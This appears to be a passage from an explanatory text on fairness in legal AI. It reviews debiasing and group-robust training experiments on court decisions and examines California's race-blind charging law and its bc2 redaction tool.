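Yasmina El Kacemi and two colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tried to measure this in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. They used 11,000 Strasbourg judgments, 9,000 for training and 1,000 each for tuning and testing. The model was LegalBERT, a version of BERT trained on 12 gigabytes of English legal text. It had to predict, from the facts of a case, which of ten articles the applicant said the state had violated.

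The initials SCM stand for the stereotype content model, a theory in psychology. It holds that stereotypes vary mainly along two dimensions, warmth (is this group friendly and honest?) and competence (is it capable?). The Amsterdam team chose 19 pairs of opposites for each dimension, such as "honest" and "deceptive" or "capable" and "incapable". During training they added a penalty to the model's ordinary error:

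total loss = classification error + λ × average of max(0, cos(h₁, h₂) + 0.5)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the model's vectors for the two words in a pair, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A pair with a cosine of 0.3 adds 0.8 to the average, a pair at −0.2 adds 0.3, and a pair at −0.5 or below adds nothing. Training therefore pushes the opposites apart. The team tried four values of λ and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on the tuning cases.

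They trained every version five times with different random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. They decided in advance that only a drop of at least 0.05 in the gap between groups would count as a meaningful improvement. They also ran two control experiments. In the first, they paired the same words at random, so "honest" might be matched with "haphazard". In the second, they replaced the opposites with pairs such as "man" and "woman" for gender, and for ethnicity they paired words for minorities with neutral words such as "citizen".

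The table gives averages over the five seeds. Each experiment had its own unpenalised models for comparison. The gaps are differences in the share of documents for which the model predicted a given article, averaged over the seven articles with enough test cases. A gap of 0.149 means about 15 percentage points.

| Measure | No penalty | Warmth and competence pairs | No penalty, second set | Shuffled pairs |
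|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.670 | 0.656 | 0.661 | 0.657 |
| Gap, gender | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| Gap, ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Change in prediction when only the top 5% of the text remains | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.123 | 0.162 |

Neither penalty came near the threshold of 0.05. A measure based on equalised odds did no better, since the gap in error rates fell from 0.216 to 0.193 for gender but rose from 0.185 to 0.203 for ethnicity. None of the four values of λ brought the average gap in predictions below that of the unpenalised model. The "man" and "woman" pairs also made no difference. El Kacemi and colleagues note that Brandl and colleagues had already found that other fairness methods brought no consistent improvement on cases from the same court.

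A study that used only the first seed could have reported success. With that seed, the penalty raised macro-F1 by 0.014 and cut the ethnicity gap for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, from 0.319 to 0.260. That reduction was statistically significant and larger than the team's threshold. Over all five seeds, however, the penalty lowered macro-F1 by an average of 0.014 and the improvement on Article 6 did not persist, so claims about debiasing that rest on one training run deserve little weight.

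### What the null result can and cannot rule out

The corpus does not give applicants' gender or ethnicity, so the team inferred both from keywords in the judgments. For gender they used 40 words, including "she", "mother" and "wife" but also "he", "father" and "husband". They put documents containing any of these words in one group and the rest in another. The test set had 931 documents in the first group and 69 in the second. The "gender gap" therefore compares judgments that mention a man or a woman with judgments that mention neither, which could include cases brought by companies. It does not measure whether the model handles women's cases differently from men's.

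The ethnicity groups are more useful but still rough. The 23 keywords include "Roma", "Kurdish" and "refugee", along with "Christian", "Orthodox", "race" and "minority", and 136 test documents contained at least one. A judgment can mention a minority without the applicant belonging to it. The model also received only the first and last 256 word pieces of each document, and about 80% of the documents were longer than that, so a document could be grouped by a keyword the model never received. As a check, the team used software that recognises names of ethnic and other groups, which found 59 documents. The penalty made no consistent difference to that grouping either.

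The target labels are also a problem because they record the applicants' own complaints, and different groups may well complain of different things. Suppose 30% of the cases that mention refugees involve a complaint of inhuman treatment, compared with 15% of other cases. A model that predicted every complaint correctly would have a gap of 0.15. Removing stereotypes would not shrink that gap, nor should it. The error-rate measure avoids this problem by comparing cases with the same label, so it is better evidence that the penalty did not help.

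The penalty was a weak way to reduce stereotypes. It pushes "honest" away from "deceptive" but doesn't change the distance between "Roma" and "deceptive", which is where a stereotype about Roma people would be, as the team acknowledges. The control with gender words has a similar weakness. It uses the same formula to push "man" and "woman" apart but doesn't move a word like "burglary". Hard debiasing, by contrast, moves "burglary" until it is equally far from both. So the null result counts against this family of penalties, but doesn't show what deleting the gender direction would do to Strasbourg predictions.

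### Less faithful explanations

The penalty's one consistent effect was on explanations of the model's predictions. Developers often explain a prediction with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each piece of the text contributed to it. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction. One test of faithfulness keeps only the pieces that SHAP ranks highest, masks the rest, and measures how much the prediction changes. If the top pieces drove the prediction, it should hardly change.

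The warmth and competence penalty raised the average change in the model's output from 0.128 to 0.170 when only the top 5% of the text remained. The change also rose in all five seeds when 1% or 10% remained. A second explanation method, integrated gradients, gave similar results, though they were noisy at 10%. The shuffled pairs had nearly the same effect, so the cause seems to be the forced separation of word vectors rather than stereotypes. Explanations became less faithful in four of six further runs on two general-purpose models, BERT and RoBERTa.

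It's unclear how much this matters in practice. Documents that are almost entirely masks look nothing like the text a model was trained on, so predictions on them may be unreliable. Even without the penalty, keeping 10% of the text gave almost the same result as keeping 1% (0.128 and 0.129), although ten times as much text should have brought the prediction much closer to the original. The test may therefore partly measure how the model reacts to heavily masked text. Results on a companion test, which removes the top pieces and keeps the rest, barely changed under the penalty.

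Here the explanations changed while the disparity stayed the same, so a shift in the words that a model seems to rely on is poor evidence that its decisions have become fairer. An auditor needs to compare outcomes and errors for real groups. This is possible for the Strasbourg court because the FairLex benchmark includes cases from that court and records the applicant's gender. A developer could apply hard debiasing or fine-tuning to a legal model, train it on those cases, and check whether its error rates for men and women become more similar.

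## Training for equal accuracy across groups: four courts' decisions

Group-robust training works directly on a model's errors, so the developer has to know which group each training case belongs to. Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) ran the first broad test of this training on legal text in *FairLex*, using decisions from four court systems. The methods sometimes helped the worst-served group but more often hurt it. In some cases they made performance more equal across groups by lowering it overall.

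### Ten ways to group the cases

| Source | Cases | What the model predicts | Groupings |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, Strasbourg | 11,000 | Which of ten articles the court found violated, if any | Defendant state, applicant's gender, applicant's age |
| US Supreme Court | 9,262 | Which of 14 subject areas the case belongs to | Type of respondent, liberal or conservative direction of the decision |
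| Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland | 85,000 | Whether the court approved or dismissed the request | Language, legal area, region |
| Chinese criminal courts | 100,000 | Length of the prison sentence, in six bands | Defendant's gender, region |

The US task is to sort opinions by subject, such as criminal procedure or civil rights, so an error there means a case in the wrong category rather than a wrongly predicted ruling. In all four datasets, the training cases are older than the test cases.

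Chalkidis and colleagues define a fair model as one that performs equally well for every group. They calculated macro-F1 for each group and reported the average across groups, the worst group's score, and the spread. The spread is the standard deviation of the group scores, which for two groups is half the difference between the two scores.

Ordinary training left clear gaps between groups. The Strasbourg model scored 54.4 on cases brought by men and 60.6 on cases brought by women. (The paper's text gives this gap as 16.2 points, but its table shows 6.2.) The same model scored 46.2 for applicants aged 35 or under and 59.7 for the middle age group. The Chinese model scored 66.8 on cases from Beijing and 56.4 on cases from Sichuan.

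A shortage of cases does not explain most of these gaps. By the team's count, the smallest group had the worst score in only four of the ten groupings. In the Swiss data, public law had the most training cases but the lowest score, at 56.9, compared with 83.4 for criminal law. An earlier study of that data suggested that Swiss criminal case law is more uniform, which would make the outcomes easier to predict.

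### How the training methods work

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the correct labels. Only 8% of the Chinese training cases have a female defendant, so a model can do badly on women's cases and still have a low average loss.

Balanced sampling changes the mix of groups in each batch, the small set of cases that the algorithm processes at one time. A random batch of 16 Chinese cases would contain about one female defendant, while a balanced batch contains eight. Unlike reweighing, balanced sampling ignores the labels. Chalkidis and colleagues tested it alone and then with each of four methods that change the loss.

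Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) gives each group g a weight w and updates the weights after every batch:

total loss = sum over groups of w(g) × L(g)

new w(g) = old w(g) × e^L(g) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

Here L(g) is the average loss for group g. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9. The new weights are 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses stay the same, the next update makes them 0.27 and 0.73, and the second group soon dominates the training. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), a paper on medical data, explains that a developer may not know what mix of groups a model will be used on, so Group DRO prepares it for the worst possible mix. That mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the method in effect minimises that group's loss.

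V-REx adds a penalty for differences between groups:

total loss = average loss + λ × variance of the group losses

As before, λ sets the strength of the penalty. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) also adds a penalty, which is large if the model could do better on one group by adjusting its final step for that group alone. This penalty is meant to produce a model that can use the same final step for every group.

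Adversarial removal tries to hide the group from the model. A second classifier, the adversary, guesses the group from the main model's internal representation of the text:

total loss = prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

Because of the minus sign, the main model can lower its total loss by increasing the adversary's error. If this works fully, the adversary predicts the group no better than chance.

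### What happened to the worst group

No method reliably raised the worst group's score above its level under ordinary training. Across the ten groupings, the score rose in four with balanced sampling alone, four with Group DRO, three with IRM, three with V-REx and one with adversarial removal, and it fell in the rest. Some of the changes are as small as 0.1 points and mean little. The table shows five results, with the score under ordinary training first.

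| Grouping and method | Average | Spread | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, defendant state, Group DRO | 53.2 → 55.0 | 8.3 → 5.2 | 44.9 → 49.8 |
| Switzerland, language, Group DRO | 67.8 → 70.5 | 2.1 → 0.6 | 65.0 → 69.9 |
| Switzerland, legal area, Group DRO | 69.4 → 57.5 | 9.6 → 5.6 | 56.9 → 52.6 |
| China, defendant's gender, Group DRO | 60.2 → 59.2 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 60.1 → 57.9 |
| US, direction of decision, adversarial removal | 78.1 → 41.0 | 1.6 → 0.8 | 76.6 → 40.3 |

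The Strasbourg cases fall into two groups, those against central and eastern European states (80% of the training data) and those against all other states. The result is close to what a developer would hope for, since the worse group gained almost 5 points and the better one lost about 1 (from 61.5 to 60.2, calculated from the averages). But balanced sampling alone had already raised the worse group to 48.9, so Group DRO's changing weights added less than a point.

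Group DRO also worked well across the three languages of the Swiss decisions, but it failed when the team grouped the same decisions by legal area. The spread fell by 4 points, but so did the worst group's score, and the average dropped by 12. With an average of 57.5 and a spread of 5.6, none of the four areas could have scored much above 67, so the score for criminal law must have dropped sharply. This may be because Group DRO put its weight on training cases outside the four areas that the team scored, which made up about a fifth of the Swiss training set.

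Adversarial removal halved the spread on the US decisions, but the two groups' scores fell from about 77 and 80 to about 40 and 42. With the US cases grouped by type of respondent, the average fell from 75.1 to 56.9. The information it removes is probably too closely tied to the subject of the case. For instance, criminal appeals usually set a person against a public body, so a model that can't recognise the type of respondent will find it harder to recognise criminal procedure.

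The same technique did much less damage in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022). Hiding the defendant state from models trained on the court's cases lowered macro-F1 by between 0.3 and 2 points on four prediction tasks. The aim was for the models to rely on the paragraphs that legal experts consider relevant. When the task was to predict which articles the court found violated, the overlap with the experts' choices rose from 41.9% to 43.6%, well within the margin of error. It reached 46.0% when the models were also prevented from using the document's length and some telltale words. This is still low, since paragraphs chosen at random would overlap by 36.7%. The paper does not report whether accuracy became more equal between states.

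### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term levelling down for making a better-served group worse off to close a gap, with no benefit to anyone. Its example is a system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. A developer can lower the threshold for flagging Black patients until lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer could still close it by missing more cancers in white patients.

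The V-REx formula can encourage this. In the earlier example, the two groups' losses of 0.4 and 0.9 have an average of 0.65 and a variance of 0.0625. If the first group's loss rises to 0.9, the average goes up by 0.25 and the variance falls to zero. When λ is above 4, this lowers the total, so training favours a model that is equally bad for both groups. Group DRO doesn't reward this change, because the worst loss is 0.9 either way, but if it minimises only the worst group's loss, it doesn't penalise the change either.

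Mittelstadt and colleagues add that researchers often publish only the size of the gap, which hides levelling down. In the US example, a reader who saw only the spread would think that adversarial removal had doubled the model's fairness. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. If the minimum were each group's score under ordinary training, it would rule out the US model, the Swiss model grouped by legal area, and the Strasbourg model, where one group lost about a point and the other gained five. Many people would accept the Strasbourg trade, so choosing the minimum requires a judgement about fairness.

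A model can also look fair because it is weak. *HALF* ran the Strasbourg test on eight general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025. Three small Llama models scored 12.3 to 24.8 on macro-F1, and their gaps between groups averaged 1.3 to 1.7 points. Four stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 46.0 to 60.2 and had gaps of 5.0 to 6.9 points. On the paper's fairness scale from 0 to 1, the Llama models scored at least 0.75 and the stronger ones at most 0.40. The paper suggests that better legal reasoning may make a model more sensitive to who the parties are. A simpler explanation is that when a model scores very low overall, its scores have little room to differ between groups.

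### A second test on Strasbourg cases

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, tried several fairness methods on 4,500 Strasbourg cases, each with a single violated article. This was an easier task, and ordinary training left almost no gap for these methods to close. The model scored 83.1 on cases against eastern European states and 83.3 on the rest.

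Group DRO changed these scores to 83.6 and 80.6, creating a gap of 3 points. A method that penalises overconfident predictions produced a gap of about the same size, but its scores, 84.2 and 87.1, were both higher than under ordinary training. Reporting only the gap would make the two methods look equally bad. The test set had only 500 cases. If a fifth of them were against states outside eastern Europe, as in the training data, that group had about 100 cases, and differences of 3 points could be due to chance.

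Brandl and colleagues also measured how accurately a separate classifier could predict the type of defendant state from the model's internal representation. One method cut that classifier's accuracy from 75% to 63%, but the performance gap between groups rose from 0.2 to 0.5 points. Developers therefore can't assume that hiding the group will equalise performance, or the reverse.

The fairness methods also hardly changed how faithful the models' explanations were. On a faithfulness test, the models scored 77.4 with ordinary training and between 77.0 and 78.8 with the fairness methods. By contrast, the penalty in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* made explanations less faithful.

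Brandl and colleagues found a more basic limit in a control experiment outside law. They removed every male nurse and every female surgeon from a training set of short biographies of medical workers, then tested how well models predicted occupations in a normal test set. Group DRO scored zero on male nurses because none of the men's biographies in the training data was labelled "nurse", however much weight they were given. Replacing names and gendered words with neutral ones raised the score to 61.5. Legal data could have the same problem. If a court had refused bail to everyone in some group, giving their cases extra weight would only make the model more confident in predicting refusal for that group.

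### Equal accuracy and equal treatment

Except for the US task, these scores measure how well a model predicts what a court did. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that the "ground truth" in the other three datasets is only what judges decided under a particular legal system. They describe the Chinese task as predicting "crime severity", but the label is the length of the prison sentence. If courts gave one group longer sentences for the same conduct, the data would record that group's crimes as more severe.

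Suppose a court decides 100 pairs of bail applications. The two applicants in each pair have identical cases, but one belongs to group a and the other to group b. The court grants bail to both applicants in 50 pairs, to neither in 30, and only to the applicant from group a in the remaining 20. Compare two models:

| | Accuracy, group a | Accuracy, group b | Bail granted, a | Bail granted, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
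| Model 1 copies the court exactly | 100% | 100% | 70 | 50 |
| Model 2 gives both applicants the court's answer for group a | 100% | 80% | 70 | 70 |

Model 1 satisfies equalised odds and has no accuracy gap or levelling down, but it repeats all 20 cases of unequal treatment. Model 2 treats every pair alike, but it has a 20-point accuracy gap because the test counts each of those 20 corrections as an error. Group-robust training would push Model 2 towards Model 1. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) states more generally that good performance for the worst-served group does not imply that a model meets other fairness criteria.

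Testing on new cases from the same courts doesn't help detect a model's reliance on legally irrelevant details. *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that if such a detail predicts outcomes in the training cases, it usually does so in the test cases too. A model that relies on it therefore scores better. The accuracy gap between groups may not show which group a court treats worse, either. The Strasbourg model was less accurate for men than for women, but that doesn't show whether the court favours either.

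The Chinese data show the same difficulty in real sentences. In *Equality before the Law*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), who assembled that dataset, trained a separate "virtual judge" on theft cases from each of seven regions, then gave all seven the same test cases. Disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of the seven predicted sentences on a common scale, was 0.376, compared with 0.262 for seven models trained on random portions of one region's cases. Training separate models therefore produces some disagreement, but region seems to add to it.

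They then used adversarial removal to hide the region. With BERT, disagreement on theft fell from 0.305 to 0.175, but the average error against the real sentences rose from 5.5 to 7.8 months. For intentional injury, the error rose from 8.1 to 12.5 months. Wang and colleagues think this is understandable, because the real sentences differ between regions and a model that ignores region can't match them. That is probably part of the reason, but the adversary may also have removed useful facts about the crimes. Training one shared text encoder on all the regions, without an adversary, cut disagreement on theft almost as much (to 0.194) and reduced the error to 5.0 months. The error figures don't show how much of the adversary's added error comes from lost facts and how much from lost regional habits, because any departure from the court's sentence counts as a mistake.

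Equal accuracy is still the right goal for some tools. A lawyer who uses a model to advise clients on their chances needs to know what the court is likely to do, even if the court is biased. If the forecasts are much less accurate for applicants under 35, those applicants get worse advice, so group-robust training is reasonable to try. But if a judge uses the same model for advice on what to decide, an accurate forecast can carry past unequal treatment into the next case. The developer of a tool for judges needs labels that don't come from the court's own decisions, or an explicit rule for correcting the ones that do.

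## Hiding race from the reader: charging decisions in California

Masking removes signs of a person's group, such as race, from a document so that the reader, whether a prosecutor or a model, cannot react to them. Since January 2025, California has required prosecutors to make a first charging decision on masked police reports, and many offices use a language model to do the masking. The redaction works well, but nobody has yet shown that it changes who faces charges.

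Developers mask the text they give to models for the same reason. For example, Kapoor and colleagues replaced names in the Hindi bail documents with a placeholder. Masking needs no retraining or access to a model's internals, so it suits commercial language models that a court can only send text to. Proxies are a problem for both human readers and models, and the California scheme provides useful evidence because researchers have measured how much a masked report still reveals about race.

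### Two reviews of the same case

The state legislature passed the law, AB 2778, unanimously in 2022, and it became section 741 of the Penal Code. Under the California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024), staff or software must remove three "direct means" of identifying the race of suspects, victims and witnesses before the first review: any stated race or ethnicity, first and last names, and skin colour or complexion. Placeholders such as "Person 1" keep the account readable. A prosecutor who doesn't know the redacted information then decides only whether the case deserves any charge.

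The same prosecutor later reviews the full file, including names, photographs and video, and chooses the specific charges. A prosecutor who changes the earlier decision on whether to charge must record why, and the office must disclose the explanation on request once the case is over.

In the bicycle case, a prosecutor would first read that officers stopped "Suspect 1" on "a blue bicycle" and decide whether to proceed. The prosecutor would choose between theft and a more serious charge later, with the young man's name and photograph visible. Masking can therefore influence the final charges only indirectly, by making the prosecutor commit to an early decision and justify any change to it.

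Offices may leave ten categories of case out of masking, including homicides, sex crimes, domestic violence, gang crimes and fights captured on video. Routine cases mostly remain. The guidelines cite research suggesting that unconscious bias is most likely when prosecutors make many quick decisions, so masking may help most in these routine cases.

### The pilot in San Francisco

The law grew out of earlier experiments. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot that began in 2019 in a large county's district attorney's office. The paper doesn't name the county, but *Blind charging*, a page by the developers at Computational Policy Lab, lists San Francisco as a pilot site. The program used search patterns, lists of local street names and software that recognises people's names. It also removed locations, hair and eye colour, and officers' names, since a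 prosecutor may remember where an officer works.

The team used AUC (area under the curve) to test whether race could still be guessed. AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one case with a Black suspect and one without, in which a reader or model ranks the case with the Black suspect higher. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if a model gives scores of 80 and 40 to two cases with a Black suspect, and 60 and 20 to two cases without, it ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, failing only on 40 against 60, so its AUC is 0.75.

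| Who guessed | Information available | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Full report, without the field for race | 0.92 |
| Model | Redacted report | 0.75 |
| Member of the research team, comparing pairs | Redacted report | 0.70 |
| Member of the research team, one case at a time | Redacted report | 0.65 |
| Model | Alleged crime only | 0.63 |

The human reader did little better than a model that knew only the alleged crime, which a prosecutor has to know anyway. The model that read the redacted reports picked up more about race than the person did. The comparison is not quite even, because that model trained on hundreds of cases with answers and the person had seen answers for only 15. Still, a model may detect race in text that seems race-blind to a human reader, so a developer who masks text for a model should test it with a model.

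Prosecutors completed just over 400 masked reviews. They eventually charged 57% of those cases, compared with 52% of cases without a masked review. After adjusting for the alleged crime, the suspect's history and the individual prosecutor, the team estimated that masking multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.4. This interval is consistent with no effect, but also with a fairly large effect in either direction.

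Masking also had little to correct. In six years of earlier arrests, the team found no statistically significant difference in charging rates between white suspects and Black or Hispanic suspects when the alleged charges, recent arrests and other factors were the same. If police had overcharged one group, this comparison would not reveal it.

Prosecutors charged 68% of Hispanic suspects after a masked review and 51% without one. The team inferred Hispanic ethnicity from surnames. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment, but the sample was too small to rule out that masking raised charging rates for this group.

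Prosecutors reversed their masked decision at the second review in 144 of 416 cases, mostly from "charge" to "don't charge". Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may be harsher towards someone without a name, may expect the full file to contain more evidence than it does, or may choose "charge" when unsure because they would rather not explain a later switch to charging.

### How bc2 redacts a police report

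The pilot program needed adjusting for each area's street names and report formats, which was impractical in a state with about 600 law enforcement agencies. Muskan Walia, Joe Nudell and Alex Chohlas-Wood therefore developed a new tool, bc2, and tested it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. It works in four steps:

1. A Microsoft service converts the report, which may be a scan, into plain text.
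2. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, extracts the narrative, meaning the passages in which officers describe what happened.
3. GPT-4.1 then replaces race-related details in the narrative with placeholders.
4. The program compares the result with the original. If more than about 10% of the characters have changed, apart from the expected placeholders, it rejects the result and tries again.

Unlike a word list, a language model can use context to tell the name "Will" from the verb, or a black car from a Black driver. bc2 also removes more than the law requires, including addresses, neighbourhoods, shop names, hairstyles and eye colour, and replaces foreign-language speech with a marked translation. However, the limit in the last step is loose enough that a long narrative could gain or lose a whole sentence without exceeding it. The developers found that a stricter limit rejected harmless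 changes, such as "an" becoming "a" before a placeholder.

For a realistic test, they filed 819 public records requests and obtained 4,879 police reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states. They measured leaks in 1,067 of these reports, all with narratives of at least 250 words and no earlier redactions. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, searched the redacted narratives for anything bc2 had missed. The table shows the share of narratives with at least one missed item of each kind.

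| Item | Before redaction | First version of bc2 | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 97.8% | 11.1% | 2.1% |
| Race or ethnicity | 25.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Physical description | 23.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Location | 97.8% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

3.3% of narratives still contained something from the three legally required categories, and 6.7% contained something from any of the four. This measure is strict, since one missed name in 10,000 words counts as a failure. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a general tool for removing personal information, missed at least one name in 66.6% of the same narratives.

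The true leak rate could be higher. The developers fixed errors in bc2 that they had found in these same reports, and they acknowledge that it may do worse on new ones. They also used human checks to correct for GPT-5.5's mistakes, but the reviewer read only 25 documents with long narratives. At a leak rate of 3%, about one of those would contain a leak, which is too few to show how often GPT-5.5 misses leaks.

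Offices using bc2 reported incomplete redaction in 0.7% of the documents it processed in 2025. The denominator seems to include all 93,091 cases that Los Angeles sent for masked review, although Los Angeles did not say why any of its reviews failed. Without Los Angeles, the published counts give an overall rate of about 1.6%, with county rates ranging from zero in Lassen, Plumas and Trinity to nearly 4% in Contra Costa. All these rates count only the leaks that a prosecutor noticed and reported.

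### Guessing race from what remains

Even a perfectly redacted report can contain proxies for race. To measure them, bc2's developers took 1,445 reports that each had one arrested person of known race. They asked another language model, Grok 4.3, to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly the clues in each narrative suggested that the person was not white, with separate ratings for names, places, clothing, vehicles, religion, housing and so on. A statistical model then combined the ratings into a prediction. To imitate a redaction rule, the team left out the ratings for whatever the rule would hide.

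A prosecutor already knows which county a case comes from, so a score that rewarded the model for telling counties apart would be misleading. The team therefore calculated AUC within each county and averaged the results, giving more weight to counties with more pairs to compare.

| Information available | AUC within a county | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted narrative | 0.821 | 0.722 to 0.866 |
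| Narrative after the state's required redaction | 0.702 | 0.659 to 0.726 |
| Narrative after bc2 | 0.627 | 0.579 to 0.664 |
| Basic case facts, such as the alleged offence | 0.529 | 0.501 to 0.587 |

Reports that fully comply with the law would still let this model rank about 70 of 100 pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.702. Moving from the state's rule to bc2 lowers the AUC by 0.075. Without hiding the basic facts, further redaction could lower it by at most 0.173, to 0.529, so bc2 achieves about 43% of the possible reduction. The developers recommend that California add locations and more physical descriptions to its list of details to redact.

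The developers deliberately left in some clues to race, because removing them all would also remove the substance of the case. For instance, a victim's exact words may reveal a dialect, but the developers think a prosecutor should usually see them unaltered.

These figures describe an ideal redaction, because the team left out ratings instead of rating the text that bc2 produced. The sample also differs from California's cases because it came from 36 states and only 9% of the people arrested were neither Black nor white, whereas Hispanic people are California's largest ethnic group. A prosecutor with years of experience in one county might also notice different clues than Grok does.

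Masking has another limit that AUC doesn't measure. If most suspects in a county belong to one group, a prosecutor may assume that "Suspect 1" does too. The developers warn that this could lead to harsher decisions for everyone.

### Uptake, cost and an unpublished trial

In early 2025, shortly after the requirement took effect, the developers asked all 58 counties what they were doing. Bc2 was in use in 29 counties and other methods in 17, while seven did not reply. Five said they were not taking part: Alameda, Alpine, Glenn, Solano and San Francisco, the site of the first pilot. Some may have started since. Los Angeles began around the start of March, according to an office memo (Katz (2025), in *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging*). The San Bernardino County District Attorney used its own tool and started with cases from a single police agency.

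Seventeen offices later supplied figures for all of 2025. They used bc2 to complete masked reviews of 119,030 cases, almost half of them in Los Angeles. About 45,000 more cases entered the process without a completed review. When offices gave a reason, it was most often that the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information (about 3,700 times). They cited a missed redaction about 1,100 times, so better software would solve only part of the problem.

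Opponents of the bill had said it would be expensive and questioned whether it addressed a real problem, as the Daily Journal's *Guide for 'race blind' charging decisions suggests artificial intelligence* (2024) reported. On cost, they had a point. A state body ruled by six votes to none in August 2026 that California must reimburse local governments, because its constitution requires the state to pay for new duties it imposes on them. The decision, the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging, 24-TC-07* (2026), lists what three of them reported:

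| Local government | Method | Cost, 2024–25 | Estimate, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara County | bc2 | $2,016,723 | $4,281,029 |
| City of Sacramento | Redaction by hand | $122,278 | $244,555 |
| Sutter County | Commercial AI tool | $39,160 | $21,120 |

Bc2 is free, but Santa Clara paid for staff time, cloud hosting and work on its case management system, and had to move some police units from paper to electronic files. Sutter had not yet fully counted its prosecutors' extra time, so the figures are not directly comparable. The three governments put the statewide cost at $50 million.

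Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) planned a randomised trial to test whether race-blind review reduces bias. Their trial registration, *Blind Justice*, which shares its short title with the pilot paper, set out a plan to assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to ordinary or race-blind review. Arnold Ventures, one of the project's funders, mentions up to a dozen offices in California, Missouri and Washington in *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind*. The main outcome is the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. The team will also check whether masking changes overall charging rates and how much time it takes.

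The developers of bc2 wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but its results do not appear to be public yet. Under its plan, the trial had an 81% chance of detecting an effect if masking closed 90% of an initial gap of 2.75 percentage points. A null result would therefore not rule out a smaller benefit. It would also be hard to interpret in offices that, like San Francisco's, had no measurable gap to begin with.

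### What masking cannot reach

Masking leaves the facts in a report as the police chose to record them. If an officer writes that one young man "fled" and another "rode off", the prosecutor still sees that difference after the names are removed. Masking also cannot add a report on the suburban rider whom no patrol stopped, or correct any skew in who gets arrested. A prosecutor who treats every report alike will therefore pass on whatever differences the reports contain. Supporters can reply that the law aims only to stop prosecutors from adding bias of their own, which is a reasonable aim.

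Bias can also affect a later stage even when no one there knows the defendant's race. Lu and Mungan (2026), in *Contagious Discrimination*, show this with a mathematical model of plea bargaining. One reason for a defendant to risk a trial instead of accepting a deal is the chance to keep a clean record. People who expect the police to pick them up again soon value a clean record less, since they may lose it anyway, so they will accept a worse deal.

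In the model, the harshest offer that a first-time defendant will accept is

offer = qz − (1 − q)s − (1 − q)(1 − pq)s

Here q is the chance of conviction at trial, z is the harm from the sentence, s is the harm from a criminal record in each of two periods, and p is the chance that police will bring a charge in the second period. The first term is the expected harm from a sentence at trial. The other two are the value, now and later, of the chance of leaving court with a clean record.

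If q = 0.6, z = 10 and s = 5, a defendant with a 20% chance of another charge will accept a sentence with a burden of up to 2.24. With a 50% chance, the limit rises to 2.60, although the evidence and prosecutor are the same. The difference arises from bargaining, so it can occur even when the prosecutor does not know the defendant's race.

Lu and Mungan offer no new data, and they assume that a second conviction adds no further stigma. If it added as much as the first, avoiding a record now would be worth the same to both defendants, and the gap in offers would disappear. They expect the result to hold as long as a second conviction adds less stigma than the first, which is plausible, but they do not measure it. Their argument also concerns pleas, which California's law does not mask. It gives a reason to doubt that equal charging will produce equal sentences, but it is not evidence against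 masking charging decisions.

### Prosecutors who offset earlier disparities

Masking could also make disparities worse if some prosecutors use their knowledge of race to correct for earlier bias. Shaffer (2023), in *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline*, found evidence of such correction in 336,000 court records from North Carolina. Among defendants with similar arrests and criminal histories, each additional prior conviction raised the chance of prison by 9.0 percentage points for white defendants and 7.2 points for Black defendants. Black and white defendants with no criminal history went to prison at similar rates.

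Shaffer then linked survey answers from 203 prosecutors to their cases. The difference came entirely from prosecutors who attributed racial disparities in the justice system more to bias than to differences in conduct. Prosecutors who held the opposite view treated similar Black and white defendants alike. Shaffer suggests that the first group saw a Black defendant's prior convictions as less reliable evidence of past conduct, perhaps unconsciously. Cases within each unit of an office went to prosecutors more or less at random, so different caseloads are unlikely to explain the result.

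To estimate the effect of this discretion, Shaffer imagined a law requiring equal treatment of defendants with similar arrests and histories. In 2019, Black residents of North Carolina were 3.8 times as likely as white residents to receive a prison sentence. Under this law, they would have been 4.6 times as likely. The effect on the number of Black people in prison depends on which group's treatment becomes the standard. If courts had treated Black defendants as they treated white ones, 696 more Black people with felony records would have gone to prison that year, an increase of 25.5%. If they had treated white defendants as they treated Black ones, the number of Black people in prison would not have changed.

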